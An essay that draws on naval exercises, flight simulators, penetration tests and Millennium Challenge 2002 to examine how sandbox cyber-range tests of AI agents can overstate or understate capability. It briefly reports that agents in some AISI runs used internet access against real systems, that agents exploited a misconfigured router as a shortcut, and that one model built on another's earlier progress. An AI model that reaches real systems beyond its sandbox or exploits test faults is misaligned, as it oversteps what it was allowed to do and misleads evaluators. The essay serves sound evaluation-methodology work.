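# What military exercises, flight simulators and penetration tests teach about sandbox tests of AI agents

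## What a sandbox test claims, and why exercises, simulators and penetration tests bear on it

In a sandbox test, an AI agent pursues a task over many steps in an isolated or simulated environment. The agent is a language model run in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a command to type, software carries it out, and the model receives the result and proposes the next action. Developers and government institutes use sandbox tests to measure dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to break into computer networks, because it would be irresponsible to test that on a stranger's network. They use the score to infer what the agent could do in the real world.

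Armed forces, airlines and security firms were drawing conclusions about real performance from simulations long before there were AI agents. A navy uses an exercise to judge how its ships would fight, an airline uses a simulator session to judge whether a pilot can fly the aircraft, and a company uses a hired attacker's report to judge where its defences are weak. All of them have found that simulations can mislead. Whether their experience helps someone who designs or judges a sandbox test depends first on what such a test is meant to show.

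### How a sandbox test runs

Some of the most fully described sandbox tests concern hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, runs such tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attack and defence. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one range, "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network. The agent's task is to steal data from a protected internal database. It has to map the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine, in a chain of 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. It can use Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with attack software, and some additional hacking tools. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Because the model can hold only so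 much text at once, software condenses the record of the run as it grows.

The testers score how far along the chain the agent got and whether it reached the end. They repeat the run several times because the model makes different choices each time, even on the same network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the end in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI estimates the whole chain would take people about 20 hours.

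Sandbox designers choose how much of the real world to reproduce. AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the agent must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, says the institute moved on because the puzzles were unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers a wider range of environments, testing that OpenAI model on narrow single tasks, multi-stage operations, and attacks on current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws.

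AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, also has no planted route to the goal. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes it as the institute's hardest range so far. The agent has to take administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part of a fictional research company's network by recovering one administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

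### From a score to a claim

A result of three successes in ten runs describes one version of one model, on one network, with one set of tools and one budget. Even a newer version of the same model can score differently. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer checkpoint (a later snapshot) of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. A minister or a company's head of security wants to know whether the model could do the same to their own networks. Getting from the test result to an answer takes several steps, and each can fail separately.

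The first source of uncertainty is chance. If the runs are independent, the exact 95% interval for the underlying success rate is roughly 7% to 65% after three successes in ten runs, and about 74% to 100% after twelve in twelve. More runs would narrow these intervals but would not strengthen the rest of the inference.

A success in the sandbox may also not be the feat it appears to be. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) treats this as a matter of internal validity, which requires a clearly specified target, conditions that are necessary and sufficient for success, and a stable environment. Zero Energy did not fully meet these requirements. Zorz recounts that a misconfigured router let the agents make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The agents did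 succeed, but at a shorter task than the one AISI had designed.

External validity is whether the capability carries over to the setting that the claim is about. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks that it had already been given access to, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The last step is to infer what an adversary could do with a model from what the model can do. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the Astra models refuse such work. In remarks that Mathur quotes, AISI's researchers acknowledge that an attacker would have to get around those safeguards, find a way into the network, and avoid or outpace whoever was watching it.

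*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that, in chains of this sort, a claim can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. By that rule, twelve out of twelve cannot make up for missing evidence elsewhere. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's authority on cyber defence, interpreted the Zero Energy result in much the same way. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and that it offers no evidence about evading a capable security team. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Without evidence about defenders, then, the claim can't be made for a bank that has staff monitoring its network overnight. That gap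 matters much less for a firm that has neither such monitoring nor Zero Energy's protections.

### Overstating, understating and the threat model

Let *p*<sub>test</sub> be an agent's success rate in the sandbox and *p*<sub>real</sub> the rate the same agent would achieve against the target in the claim. The test overstates the agent's capability when *p*<sub>test</sub> is larger than *p*<sub>real</sub> and understates it when *p*<sub>test</sub> is smaller. A developer who trusts a score that is too low may release a model that can do serious harm, and one who trusts a score that is too high may needlessly withhold a useful model. Since testers can rarely observe *p*<sub>real</sub>, they have to argue from the test's features whether it overstates or understates capability.

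Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the real system in the respects that matter for its purpose. No single number can describe the fidelity of a whole simulation, because a copy of a network can run the same software as the real one but have no users. An artificiality is a feature that an exercise or test has only because it is not the real thing, and that can change the result. The word comes from naval analysis. *Did We Learn Anything From That Exercise?* (Thompson, 1982) sorts "exercise artificialities" by whether they stem from simulating combat, from the goal of the exercise or from players who exploit its rules. In one example, a safety rule keeps opposing submarines in separate depth bands to prevent collisions, which changes the distances at which sonar detects them.

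An AISI safety rule has a similar side effect. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests, to match what an attacker would have. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that the institute tightened its controls after agents used that access against real systems in a small number of runs. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. The restriction is clearly right, but a real attacker's agent could look things up and download tools, so in this respect the test probably understates what such an agent could do.

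There is experimental evidence for errors in both directions. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) took tasks in simulated everyday apps and added versions in which the simulated world could change or mislead the agent, for instance through an email asking for a new password. The instruction and the correct end state stayed the same. Across 16 models, pass rates fell by 38.2 percentage points when these hazards were present, so scores from the hazard-free versions overstate what the agents can reliably do when conditions change or mislead them. Both versions were simulated and the tasks were not attacks, so the figure should not be applied to hacking.

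The token limit is the clearest case of a test understating what an agent can do. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens on a set of shorter cyber tasks so that it can compare models over time. Under that cap, GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded on every run at five of the six longest tasks. AISI notes that with no cap the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. That is only one task, but scores on The Last Ones also kept rising up to 100 million tokens.

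The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". The NCSC warned against reading too much into them. These statements are compatible. A larger budget, better supporting software or a human helper could raise the score on that network, but that doesn't make the score a floor for a network with people defending it.

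Whether an error makes a score too high or too low also depends on the threat model, which is a stated account of who would attack what, by which means, with what resources and to what end. In Zero Energy, the agents began further inside than AISI had intended but had no login credentials. If the threat model is an overseas gang with no foothold in the company, the score is too high, because the test skips the stage in which the gang's agent would have to get in. That stage is substantial. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports an NCSC finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four routes: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and attacks on remote services. If the threat model is instead a dishonest employee with a working account, the attacker starts with more than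 the agents had, and on this point the same score is too low. A tester who has not settled on a threat model cannot tell which way the starting position biases the result.

### The three older fields

A military exercise simulates battle for the forces that may have to fight one. In a live exercise, real ships and aircraft manoeuvre against people or systems that play the adversary, without firing on them. In a wargame, the players make decisions, and rules, umpires or a computer supply the consequences. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) describes a 1905 game that corrected the Admiralty's belief that it could carry the British army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 vessels were in operation by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and Germany had won before British help could count. The handbook credits the replanning that followed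 with putting the British force in the right place in 1914. It also quotes Admiral Nimitz, who said in 1950 that players in the US Naval War College's games had foreseen everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. Both stories deserve some caution, since the ministry was promoting wargames and Nimitz was speaking to the college that had run them. But they show what is at stake, since a wrong conclusion from an exercise or wargame can lose a campaign, and the armed forces may not discover the error until the war.

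A flight simulator reproduces an aircraft's controls, handling, view and motion for a pilot in training. Its value depends on transfer, the effect of practice in a simulator on performance in the real system. In *Simulation Can Be Habit Forming* (2018), Ranaudo, a former NASA research pilot, writes that skills transfer so well from simulators for normal flight that a pilot can qualify on an aircraft type without ever having flown it. For a long time, that qualification training covered only normal flight. An American Eagle crash in Indiana in 1994 killed 68 people, and a Colgan Air crash in New York State in 2009 killed 50. Both crews had lost control in a stall or upset, and Ranaudo judges that neither was prepared to recognise it and recover. Icing played a part in both accidents, so they don't isolate the effect of what the simulators had left out. US law nonetheless required airlines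 to add stall and upset training, and simulators had to meet new modelling standards before airlines could use them to teach full stalls.

A penetration test is an authorised attack on an organisation's own systems, made to find weaknesses. The network is real, and the testers stand in for an attacker. They give the network's owner a list of the ways in that they found. AI agents have begun to do similar work. AISI used several models to look for real weaknesses, and one of them found a five-step chain that would let an ordinary user reach other users' data, for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought that a routine review would probably have missed it. It is a serious mistake to read an empty list as proof of safety, because an attacker with more time and no need for permission could still use a path that the testers had no time or permission to try.

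### What the difference of purpose weakens

Exercises and simulators mostly train people, penetration tests look for weaknesses, and sandbox tests measure capability. Wargamers have long distinguished between such purposes. The UK Ministry of Defence's handbook cites Francis McHugh, who advised in 1966 that a game should have one primary aim, either to give commanders experience of making decisions or to give them information for making them. Sandbox tests serve only to provide information, while many exercises mostly provide experience, as their reports show. Thompson writes that the report sent to a higher commander covers which training objectives the units met and contains little if any analysis of how well they could fight.

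Because of this difference, findings about learning are the hardest to apply to sandbox tests. A simulator can improve a pilot's skills, but it can also teach responses that are wrong in the air, which trainers call negative training. In research by NASA and the aerospace firm Calspan that Ranaudo describes, pilots who first practised upsets on the ground did better in a real aircraft afterwards, but ground training alone did not bring them to a satisfactory standard. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during a sandbox test, so one run cannot teach it a bad habit for the next. The aviation findings can still apply at an earlier stage, because developers also train models in simulated environments. The research method is harder to apply than the findings. Calspan could test its pilots in a real aircraft, but a tester cannot release an agent on a hospital's network to check a sandbox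 result.

Some findings concern human bodies and minds. A ground simulator cannot reproduce the accelerations that a pilot's inner ear senses in a real aircraft upset, but this limit has no counterpart in an agent that works through text. A naval officer who plays the enemy finds it hard to forget his own navy's doctrine. Something similar might happen with a model, since it also carries habits from its training into any role it plays, but that needs separate evidence.

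Advice on running a good exercise calls for more caution than records of how exercises went wrong. Thompson observes that the controlling authority may hurry the two sides into contact so that they get more fighting practice. This is sensible in training, but in a measurement it means that the tester has supplied part of the result. A sandbox designer who did the same, say by nudging a stuck agent along to see the later steps, would have to score the run differently.

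A penetration test examines the target, whereas a sandbox test uses a target network to measure the attacker's capability. Geller (2026), in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, reports that simulated attacks by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had very different results at two organisations. Penetration testers need only one working path to report a finding, however many attempts it took, but a capability score has to include the failures. A penetration tester who found Zero Energy's misconfigured router would have reported it as a success, but AISI considered it a fault in the test network and has said it will correct it in the next version.

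## Listing a test's artificialities and the direction in which each pushes the score

To judge whether a sandbox score is too high or too low, a tester must first identify what is artificial about the test. Thompson did this for fleet exercises while he was the Center for Naval Analyses' representative with the US Sixth Fleet. He listed ten artificialities in three classes, and each of the ten has a counterpart in sandbox tests.

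### Thompson's three classes

In the exercises Thompson describes, a force called Blue fights a force called Orange, which plays the enemy. His first class of artificialities comes from simulating the battle. Most obviously, nobody fires real weapons, so when a Blue ship "fires" an anti-aircraft missile, an umpire has to decide whether it would have hit. A target the umpire counts as destroyed may keep flying, so it stays on the radar screens and takes up the operators' time, which makes Blue's job harder than it would be in battle.

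The lack of real weapons also makes Blue's job easier. Umpires rule too slowly for a ship to fire again after a miss, so ships seldom use more than two missiles on a target and their stocks last longer than they would in war. Blue also loses no ships during a raid, though the attackers usually lose no aircraft either. Thompson could not determine the net effect, even on the share of incoming targets that the force stops.

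Safety rules belong to the same class. Besides the depth bands that keep opposing submarines apart, Thompson mentions a minimum height near the carrier for aircraft playing anti-ship missiles, so they don't approach as real missiles would. He reads a restriction on Blue as making Blue's problem harder than the real one, and a restriction on Orange as making it easier.

The last two entries in this class concern the enemy. American ships and aircraft stand in for foreign ones, and a manned aircraft is an easier target than a missile that flies faster and comes from further away. American officers also play the enemy's commanders, guided only by their own navy's idea of enemy doctrine. Thompson is certain that this distorts the exercise but finds it hard to say how.

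The second class comes from the scenario. An exercise designed to try out one system takes place in a small patch of ocean with prescribed tactics, and the crews can give their whole attention to a problem that in battle would be one task among many. Large free-play exercises, in which both sides choose their own actions, avoid some of this, but the controllers still tend to force an encounter. The two sides may then be unable to choose when and where to fight, and both know that a battle is coming. Forcing encounters later made the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002 notorious.

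The third class is gamesmanship and information. A battle group can sail along the edge of the exercise area and concentrate its defences on the side facing into the area, because Orange may not attack from outside. Thompson accepts hiding behind an island as a valid tactic because the island would also be there in war, unlike the exercise boundary. Blue also usually knows exactly which forces Orange has, so it can estimate how many submarines are left as it engages them. It knows how much noise they make, too, because they are American submarines.

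The final entry, poor feedback, can work against Blue. In battle, an undetected missile explodes when it hits, and the force learns it is under attack. In an exercise nothing explodes, so the force may keep its radars off to hide from an enemy that has already found it.

### Why 70 percent in an exercise is not 70 percent in battle

Thompson imagines a battle group that successfully engages 70 percent of incoming air targets in an exercise. He argues that nobody could conclude it would engage 70 percent in battle, even with the same scenario and tactics, because some artificialities made the task easier, others made it harder, and there was no accurate way to adjust for them. He also says that naval analysts had only recently accepted that artificialities work in both directions. If Thompson is right, an analyst would have to examine the particular exercise before treating 70 percent as a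 ceiling, on the grounds that exercises are easier than war, or as a floor, on the grounds that they are harder.

The navy also had no model that could predict how well a given force should do against a given opponent, so analysts could not tell whether 70 percent was better or worse than expected.

Thompson thinks it is also difficult to compare the figure from year to year, because the ships, missions, geography and simulated threat all change between exercises. A rise from 70 to 80 percent could mean that the second exercise was easier. The records are also incomplete, and analysts introduce errors when they reconstruct events from them. Chance could also produce such a rise. If each exercise had 40 independent targets, the rise would be from 28 to 32, and the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −9 to +29 percentage points. Thompson concludes that only large differences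 deserve attention, though he can't say how large.

Sandbox testers can measure trends more easily because they can give an old model and a new one the same network, but they still have to repeat the runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a set of programming tasks and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, so a gain of two or three points between models may be noise.

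Sandbox testers are hardly better able than Thompson's navy to convert a score into a real-world result. Robotics researchers have a partial solution, because they can try the same task on a real robot and in simulation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated trials with a few of these paired trials to produce a confidence interval for real performance. Where the simulated outcomes predicted the real ones poorly, adding simulated trials gave no more precision than the real trials alone. Likewise, testers learn little about real networks from a hundred more runs on a cyber range if nobody knows how closely success on the range tracks success outside it, and they can run paired trials only on networks whose owners agree.

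### Turning the list into a procedure

A tester can use Thompson's list as a set of questions. Starting from the claim and its threat model, the tester writes down the sandbox feature that corresponds to each of the ten entries. The tester then judges whether each feature makes the agent's task easier or harder than the real one, and names an observation that could prove that judgment wrong. The table does this for a typical cyber range, in Thompson's order.

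| Artificiality in a naval exercise | Counterpart in a sandbox test | Effect on the agent's task | Observation that would settle the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real weapons | Actions have no lasting consequences: noisy scanning locks no account, and a theft prompts no password change | Easier | Run the same network with lockouts and password changes switched on |
| Safety restrictions | No internet access; some tools unavailable | Harder | Put copies of public manuals and tools inside the isolated network and see whether the score rises |
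| Own ships and aircraft play the enemy's | Stand-in machines with planted flaws and no ordinary users | Usually easier, since the designer meant someone to find the flaws | Replace some stand-ins with current commercial products that have no planted flaws |
| Imperfect portrayal of enemy doctrine | A language model plays the defender, employee or customer | Either | Have people play the role on a sample of the same tasks |
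| Forced interaction | The agent starts inside the network | Easier, if the real attacker starts outside | Start some runs outside and count how many reach the usual starting point |
| Focus on a small piece of the battle | A small network with one fixed route to the goal | Usually easier, but harder if the design excludes simpler routes | Add irrelevant machines and data in some runs, and extra routes in others |
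| Exact knowledge of enemy forces | The instructions name the target or reveal that a way in exists | Easier | Remove the information from the instructions |
| Exact knowledge of enemy equipment | The model has met the test's software or a published solution in training | Easier | Build an unpublished variant of similar difficulty |
| Exploitation of exercise rules | The agent uses a fault in the test or finds a stored answer | Easier | Read the logs, close the shortcut and repeat the runs |
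| Poor feedback | A tool returns a wrong or empty result without an error message | Usually harder | Send the tool requests with known answers before testing the agent |

The "easier" and "harder" entries are expectations, and a tester should be ready to reverse them. Thompson's list also omits some features, such as a cap on tokens or computer memory, so a tester has to add them to the list.

AISI acknowledges that on its ranges the model is not penalised for actions that would trigger security alerts. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested the expectation about consequences directly by running an AI attacker on the same networks with and without an AI defender. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when it was alone and none against the most effective defence. On a simulated company network, however, a defender running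 on a smaller model failed to replace compromised passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as it had with no defender. Leaving out a defender can therefore make a range much easier or make no difference, depending on how good the defender would have been. The researchers work mainly for a security firm and a cyber range supplier, both of which have a commercial interest in the idea.

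The evidence on using language models to play people comes from simulated customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were too cooperative. They gave complete information at the start and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, and the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. A simulated customer may also volunteer facts that the agent was supposed to ask for, which *UserProxyBench* (2026) was designed to detect.

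That would suggest "easier" for this row, but Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found errors in both directions. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of runs with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Chance can't easily explain the first gap, but it probably explains part of the second, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five about a third of the time.

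The averages in that study would have hidden the problem. The tasks were spread evenly over six levels of simulated success, from 0 to 100%, so the simulated average was 50% by design. The average with Americans looks close, at 45.2%, but within the levels the simulated and real rates differed by 15.1 points on average. Errors in opposite directions had largely cancelled out, and they would not cancel in the same way on a test with a different mix of easy and hard tasks.

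Poor feedback can be the hardest artificiality to notice, because the agent's behaviour looks normal. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports four such faults in a simulated business database. In one, the database returned an empty list when it did not recognise the form of a query, so an agent that had asked a reasonable question wrongly concluded that nobody matched. In another, the database ignored misspelled field names, so an agent that believed it had filtered the records received all of them. These faults could make an agent look less capable than it was. The fourth kept the agent from reaching records outside its permitted task, so the test could not show whether the agent would misuse them. The researchers found this fault only by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent. They threw out 51 runs in all.

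The effect of shortcuts on the score is easier to determine, because the tester can close them and repeat the test. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, did this with two programming benchmarks built from the history of public software projects. It deleted the history, where the real fix might be stored, blocked nearly all network access, and compared the new scores with the old. But these restrictions also remove tools the agent would have in ordinary work, which makes the test artificial in another way. Cursor prefers tests built from private projects for that reason.

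A test of a small piece of the battle may not show how much that piece matters to the whole. Thompson points out that a squadron may take off and land with ease while nobody knows how much this contributes to the fleet's air defence. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) notes that many tests of what an agent can do once inside a network use small networks and fixed attack paths, which gives them the same weakness. But a longer scenario can conceal an ability if the agent gets stuck before reaching the part that tests it. On Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A later version of the model completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder.

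### What kind of knowledge a war game yields

Even a complete table doesn't settle how far a simulated result can support a claim about the world. Rubel (2006), who chaired the Wargaming Department at the US Naval War College, takes up that question for wargames in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*. Following the analyst John Hanley, he classifies problems by what is unknown about them. In an engineering problem, everything relevant is known. In others, the unknown is chance or an opponent's choices. In the least tractable problems, people understand important elements too poorly to state the problem in any of those forms. Rubel puts much of war in this last group.

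Rubel concludes that wargames yield "indicative" knowledge. A game can indicate what might happen and which causes might lead to which effects, but someone has to judge whether those causal links would hold in a real war. It can't establish how likely an outcome is. Rubel allows some exceptions. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally, which was a fact about federal requirements. Another exception is games in which staff officers in separate rooms pass real orders and reports to one another while the fighting is simulated. The communication is real, so researchers can treat data about it as experimental data, though most games take place only once.

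A sandbox test has a similar division, and testers can repeat it easily. On a cyber range the agent runs real commands against real software, so twelve successes in twelve runs are experimental evidence that the model can break that software in that configuration. The company, its staff and their habits are invented, so any evidence the test gives about robbing an actual company without being caught is indicative in Rubel's sense.

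His account of the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000 shows how one artificiality can invalidate a conclusion. The game was meant to explore rapid decisions by commanders linked through a computer network. A small group of experts played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, made quick and aggressive decisions. That let the commanders strike first and win overwhelmingly, and the assessment afterwards attributed the victory to the speed of networked command. Rubel, who had watched the game, thought the political decisions were so unrealistic that the assessment was invalid. In Thompson's terms, the directors had forced the interaction.

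Rubel also warns against giving a finding more weight the more wargames it appears in, as one military organisation did. He imagines two games in which several ships of the same new type are lost. The first is designed to examine how well the ships can defend themselves. In the second, the umpires sink them on purpose to see how the players report losses, so the two games don't confirm each other. For the same reason, an agent's success on five cyber ranges doesn't confirm that it can break into a network if all five start it inside.

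### Whether a list without sizes is useful

If six features of a test make it easier than reality and four make it harder, those directions alone don't show how far to correct the score, or even whether to raise or lower it. A decision-maker could reasonably doubt that listing them helps. Thompson concedes most of this, since he has no formula for turning an exercise result into a battle result. But he recommends applying professional judgement to each artificiality separately instead of to the whole group at once. He says the numbers, read with an understanding of the artificialities and errors behind them, are then "better than a blind guess".

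Thompson argues for this without testing it, but there are good reasons to agree with him. One is that a critic can test a judgement about a single artificiality, such as "the memory limit lowers the score", but has nothing specific to check in "the test is fairly realistic". For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran one model on the same programming tasks under six settings for computing resources, from a strict cap at the recommended amount to no cap. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strict cap.

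Guessing would not have been enough, because raising the memory cap to three times the recommended amount stopped many runs from crashing but barely changed the score. Most of those runs would have failed anyway. The agent began to succeed with methods that needed more memory only when the cap was raised above that level. When the engineers repeated the experiment with other Anthropic models, the effect had the same direction but a different size. On a second set of tasks, five times the memory added just 1.54 points, so the size measured on one test would have been a poor guide to the size on the other.

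Knowing only the direction in which each artificiality pushes the score is also enough for some decisions, provided that the threat model is definite. If the claim is about small firms that nobody monitors, the lack of defenders in the test is not an artificiality, because the real targets have none either. If every remaining artificiality makes the agent's task harder, the tester can treat the score as a lower bound, apart from the uncertainty due to chance, without knowing how large each effect is. If some make the task harder and others make it easier, the score is not a bound in either direction. Testers can then use the list to decide which experiments to run first, and they need the results before they can adjust the score numerically.

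Thompson's reply does not remove the problem that judgement can be biased. Rubel observes that the sponsors of wargames are almost never objective about them. A developer who hopes to release a model has a reason to find features that make the test too easy, and a firm that sells defences has a reason to find features that make it too hard. Asking for an observation in every row of the table limits this bias, but someone other than the sponsor should still fill it in.

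The other difficulty is that artificialities interact. Allen (1992), in *Simulation Support of Large-Scale Exercises*, studied two large US Army exercises in Germany for RAND. Units in the field that had been wiped out could return to play after about four hours, so intelligence staff tracking the enemy's losses kept seeing destroyed units reappear with no sign of having been rebuilt. Allen found that organisers could compensate for any one artificiality but might create others elsewhere in the exercise by doing so.

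A sandbox designer can run into the same problem. Suppose the designer adds a defender who looks for stolen data leaving the network, but the range has no outside connection. The defender has nothing to detect, so the score stays the same and the tester wrongly concludes that defenders make no difference. The safe way to find out whether they do is to add a simulated outside connection and run the test with neither feature, with each alone, and with both.

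## Letting the simulated opponent act freely and win

A designer who adds a defender to a cyber range must decide what the defender may do and what happens to the test if the defender wins. Organisers of military exercises must decide the same things about the opposing force, the people or systems that play the adversary. An opposing force that wins early can ruin an expensive schedule, so organisers are tempted to restrict it. They restricted it in Millennium Challenge 2002, and participants left an unusually full record of how this affected the result.

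### Millennium Challenge 2002

US Joint Forces Command ran the exercise for three weeks in the summer of 2002 to test new ideas for winning wars quickly. It cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members, according to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015). Live troops manoeuvred at nine sites, and computer models simulated the rest of a war set in 2007. An American force called Blue, with a staff of 350, faced a Red force of 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general. General Kernan, who headed the command, promised beforehand that there would be free play and that Red could win.

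Van Riper had complained about the previous year's exercise. Its controllers had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then told Congress that the exercise had supported its ideas.

Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) is dated 12 August 2002. The National Security Archive (2024), which publishes declassified US documents, reports that the Pentagon released part of it only in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it. Van Riper is a partisan source because he commanded one side and already distrusted the ideas being tested. But he reproduces messages from the control group, the staff who ran the exercise and ruled on its outcomes, and these are stronger evidence than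 his opinions.

Some limits on Red were in place before the fighting began. Red could not interfere with Blue's deployment, so the American fleet was already in the Gulf when play started. From 9 p.m. to 9 a.m., Red could take significant offensive action only in response to Blue. The control group explained that Blue had too few staff to fight around the clock. The messages show that the controllers rewrote this night rule twice within days. By 29 July, only Blue could start a fight on land at night, although Zenko describes the rule as binding both sides equally.

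Blue also had weapons that did not exist yet. Van Riper calculated that Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than the navy would have owned, even if the first batch had arrived a year early. He warned against drawing any conclusion from Blue's success at missile defence.

Early in the exercise, Blue issued an ultimatum that Van Riper was sure Red's leaders could not accept, so he decided to strike first. Red fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, and sent speedboats loaded with explosives at the fleet. Zenko reports that the barrage overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier. By Van Riper's account, the attack was over in five or ten minutes.

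A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare assessed the fleet ship by ship and judged the losses heavy. The control group ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. It counted several ships as fully operational that the officer considered out of action. Van Riper says the controllers started from the smallest number of ships that Blue needed to carry on and worked backwards to their figure. In Zenko's account, Kernan ordered the controllers to refloat the fleet.

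Red soon lost its freedom to act. On 29 July, the exercise director began giving instructions directly to the officer playing Van Riper's chief of staff, and Van Riper stepped down as commander. The controllers had Red's air defence units switch on their radars so that Blue could find and bomb them, and planned to switch off any that survived. They also forbade Red to fire on the aircraft carrying Blue's troops.

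By August, the controllers were giving Blue results it had failed to achieve. Blue could not assemble enough force to attack four disputed islands, so the control group had Red's troops on two of them surrender. When Blue was hunting for Red's commander, Red's staff entered his location in the simulation, but Blue's sensors still didn't find him. From 5 August the staff scripted his location each day, until his planned death on 9 August.

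Van Riper rated each artificiality by how much it would affect a judgement of Blue's ideas. He considered the biased news coverage a minor problem, the night rule a significant one, and the loss of an enemy who could think, adapt and win a very significant one. He could not see how anyone could use a scripted event as evidence. Joint Forces Command later acknowledged in its 752-page report, as Zenko recounts, that scripting had ensured a Blue victory. Senior officers had meanwhile told the press that the exercise had validated all 11 of its main concepts.

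### When a reset is defensible

Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), an essay on a naval history blog, defends restoring the fleet. It argues that an exercise is not a sports match, and that if one side does something unexpected that would end a real operation, it makes sense to learn from it, reset and continue. By his own account, Kernan had little choice, because troops were waiting at two American bases and off the coast of San Diego for a live assault that had to take place within a 36-hour window. If the exercise had ended with the loss of the fleet, they would have gone home without trying the assault.

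This is a good defence of the reset, but it doesn't support the conclusion that the command drew. The first strike fully tested whether Blue's fleet could survive in those waters, and Blue failed. The rest of the exercise could at best show how Blue would do if its fleet had survived. Blue's chance of winning the whole war is its chance of surviving the strike multiplied by its chance of winning if it survives.

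The same accounting works for a sandbox test. Suppose a defender expels an agent in 8 of 10 runs, and the tester restores the agent's access each time to see the later steps. If the agent then reaches its goal in 6 of those 8 runs, the tester learns something about the later steps. Those six successes do not count towards the agent's success rate against that defender, which can be no higher than 2 in 10. This accounting does not make the exercise's results after 29 July valid, because by then the controllers were choosing outcomes as well as starting positions.

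A reset can also fail by leaving an earlier attacker's work in place. When RAND, an American research institute, ran AI models on a set of hacking challenges, one model exploited progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target. If a range keeps the openings an earlier attacker made, the test is too easy for the next one, unless the threat model includes a network that someone has already broken into.

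Some modelling errors favoured Red, which makes the fleet's losses harder to interpret. Van Riper himself reports that, after the strike, the staff discovered that Blue's defensive missiles could not shoot down air-launched missiles in the linked simulations. The naval expert then reassessed the damage without any hits by air-launched missiles, and only one ship, the cruiser Antietam, came off the list of losses.

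The blog Naval Gazing describes larger errors, based on an interview with some of the generals. The model of the fleet's defences kept trying to shoot down airliners, so the staff turned it off. The real ships also had to stay in a small box to avoid civilian traffic, and when they entered it, the computer moved the simulated ships much closer to shore than the fleet would have gone in a war. If both stories are true, Red could attack a defenceless fleet at close range. The expert's correction would not have fixed either problem. But the blog's author says he cannot verify the accounts, and the official report does not mention these errors as the cause of the losses.

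So nobody can say with confidence how many ships a real fleet would have lost. That uncertainty doesn't justify the figure of four, which the controllers had chosen for another reason. They could have corrected the faulty models and rerun the strike. A sandbox tester should do the same when a defender wins suspiciously fast, since the defender, like an attacker, may have exploited a fault in the range.

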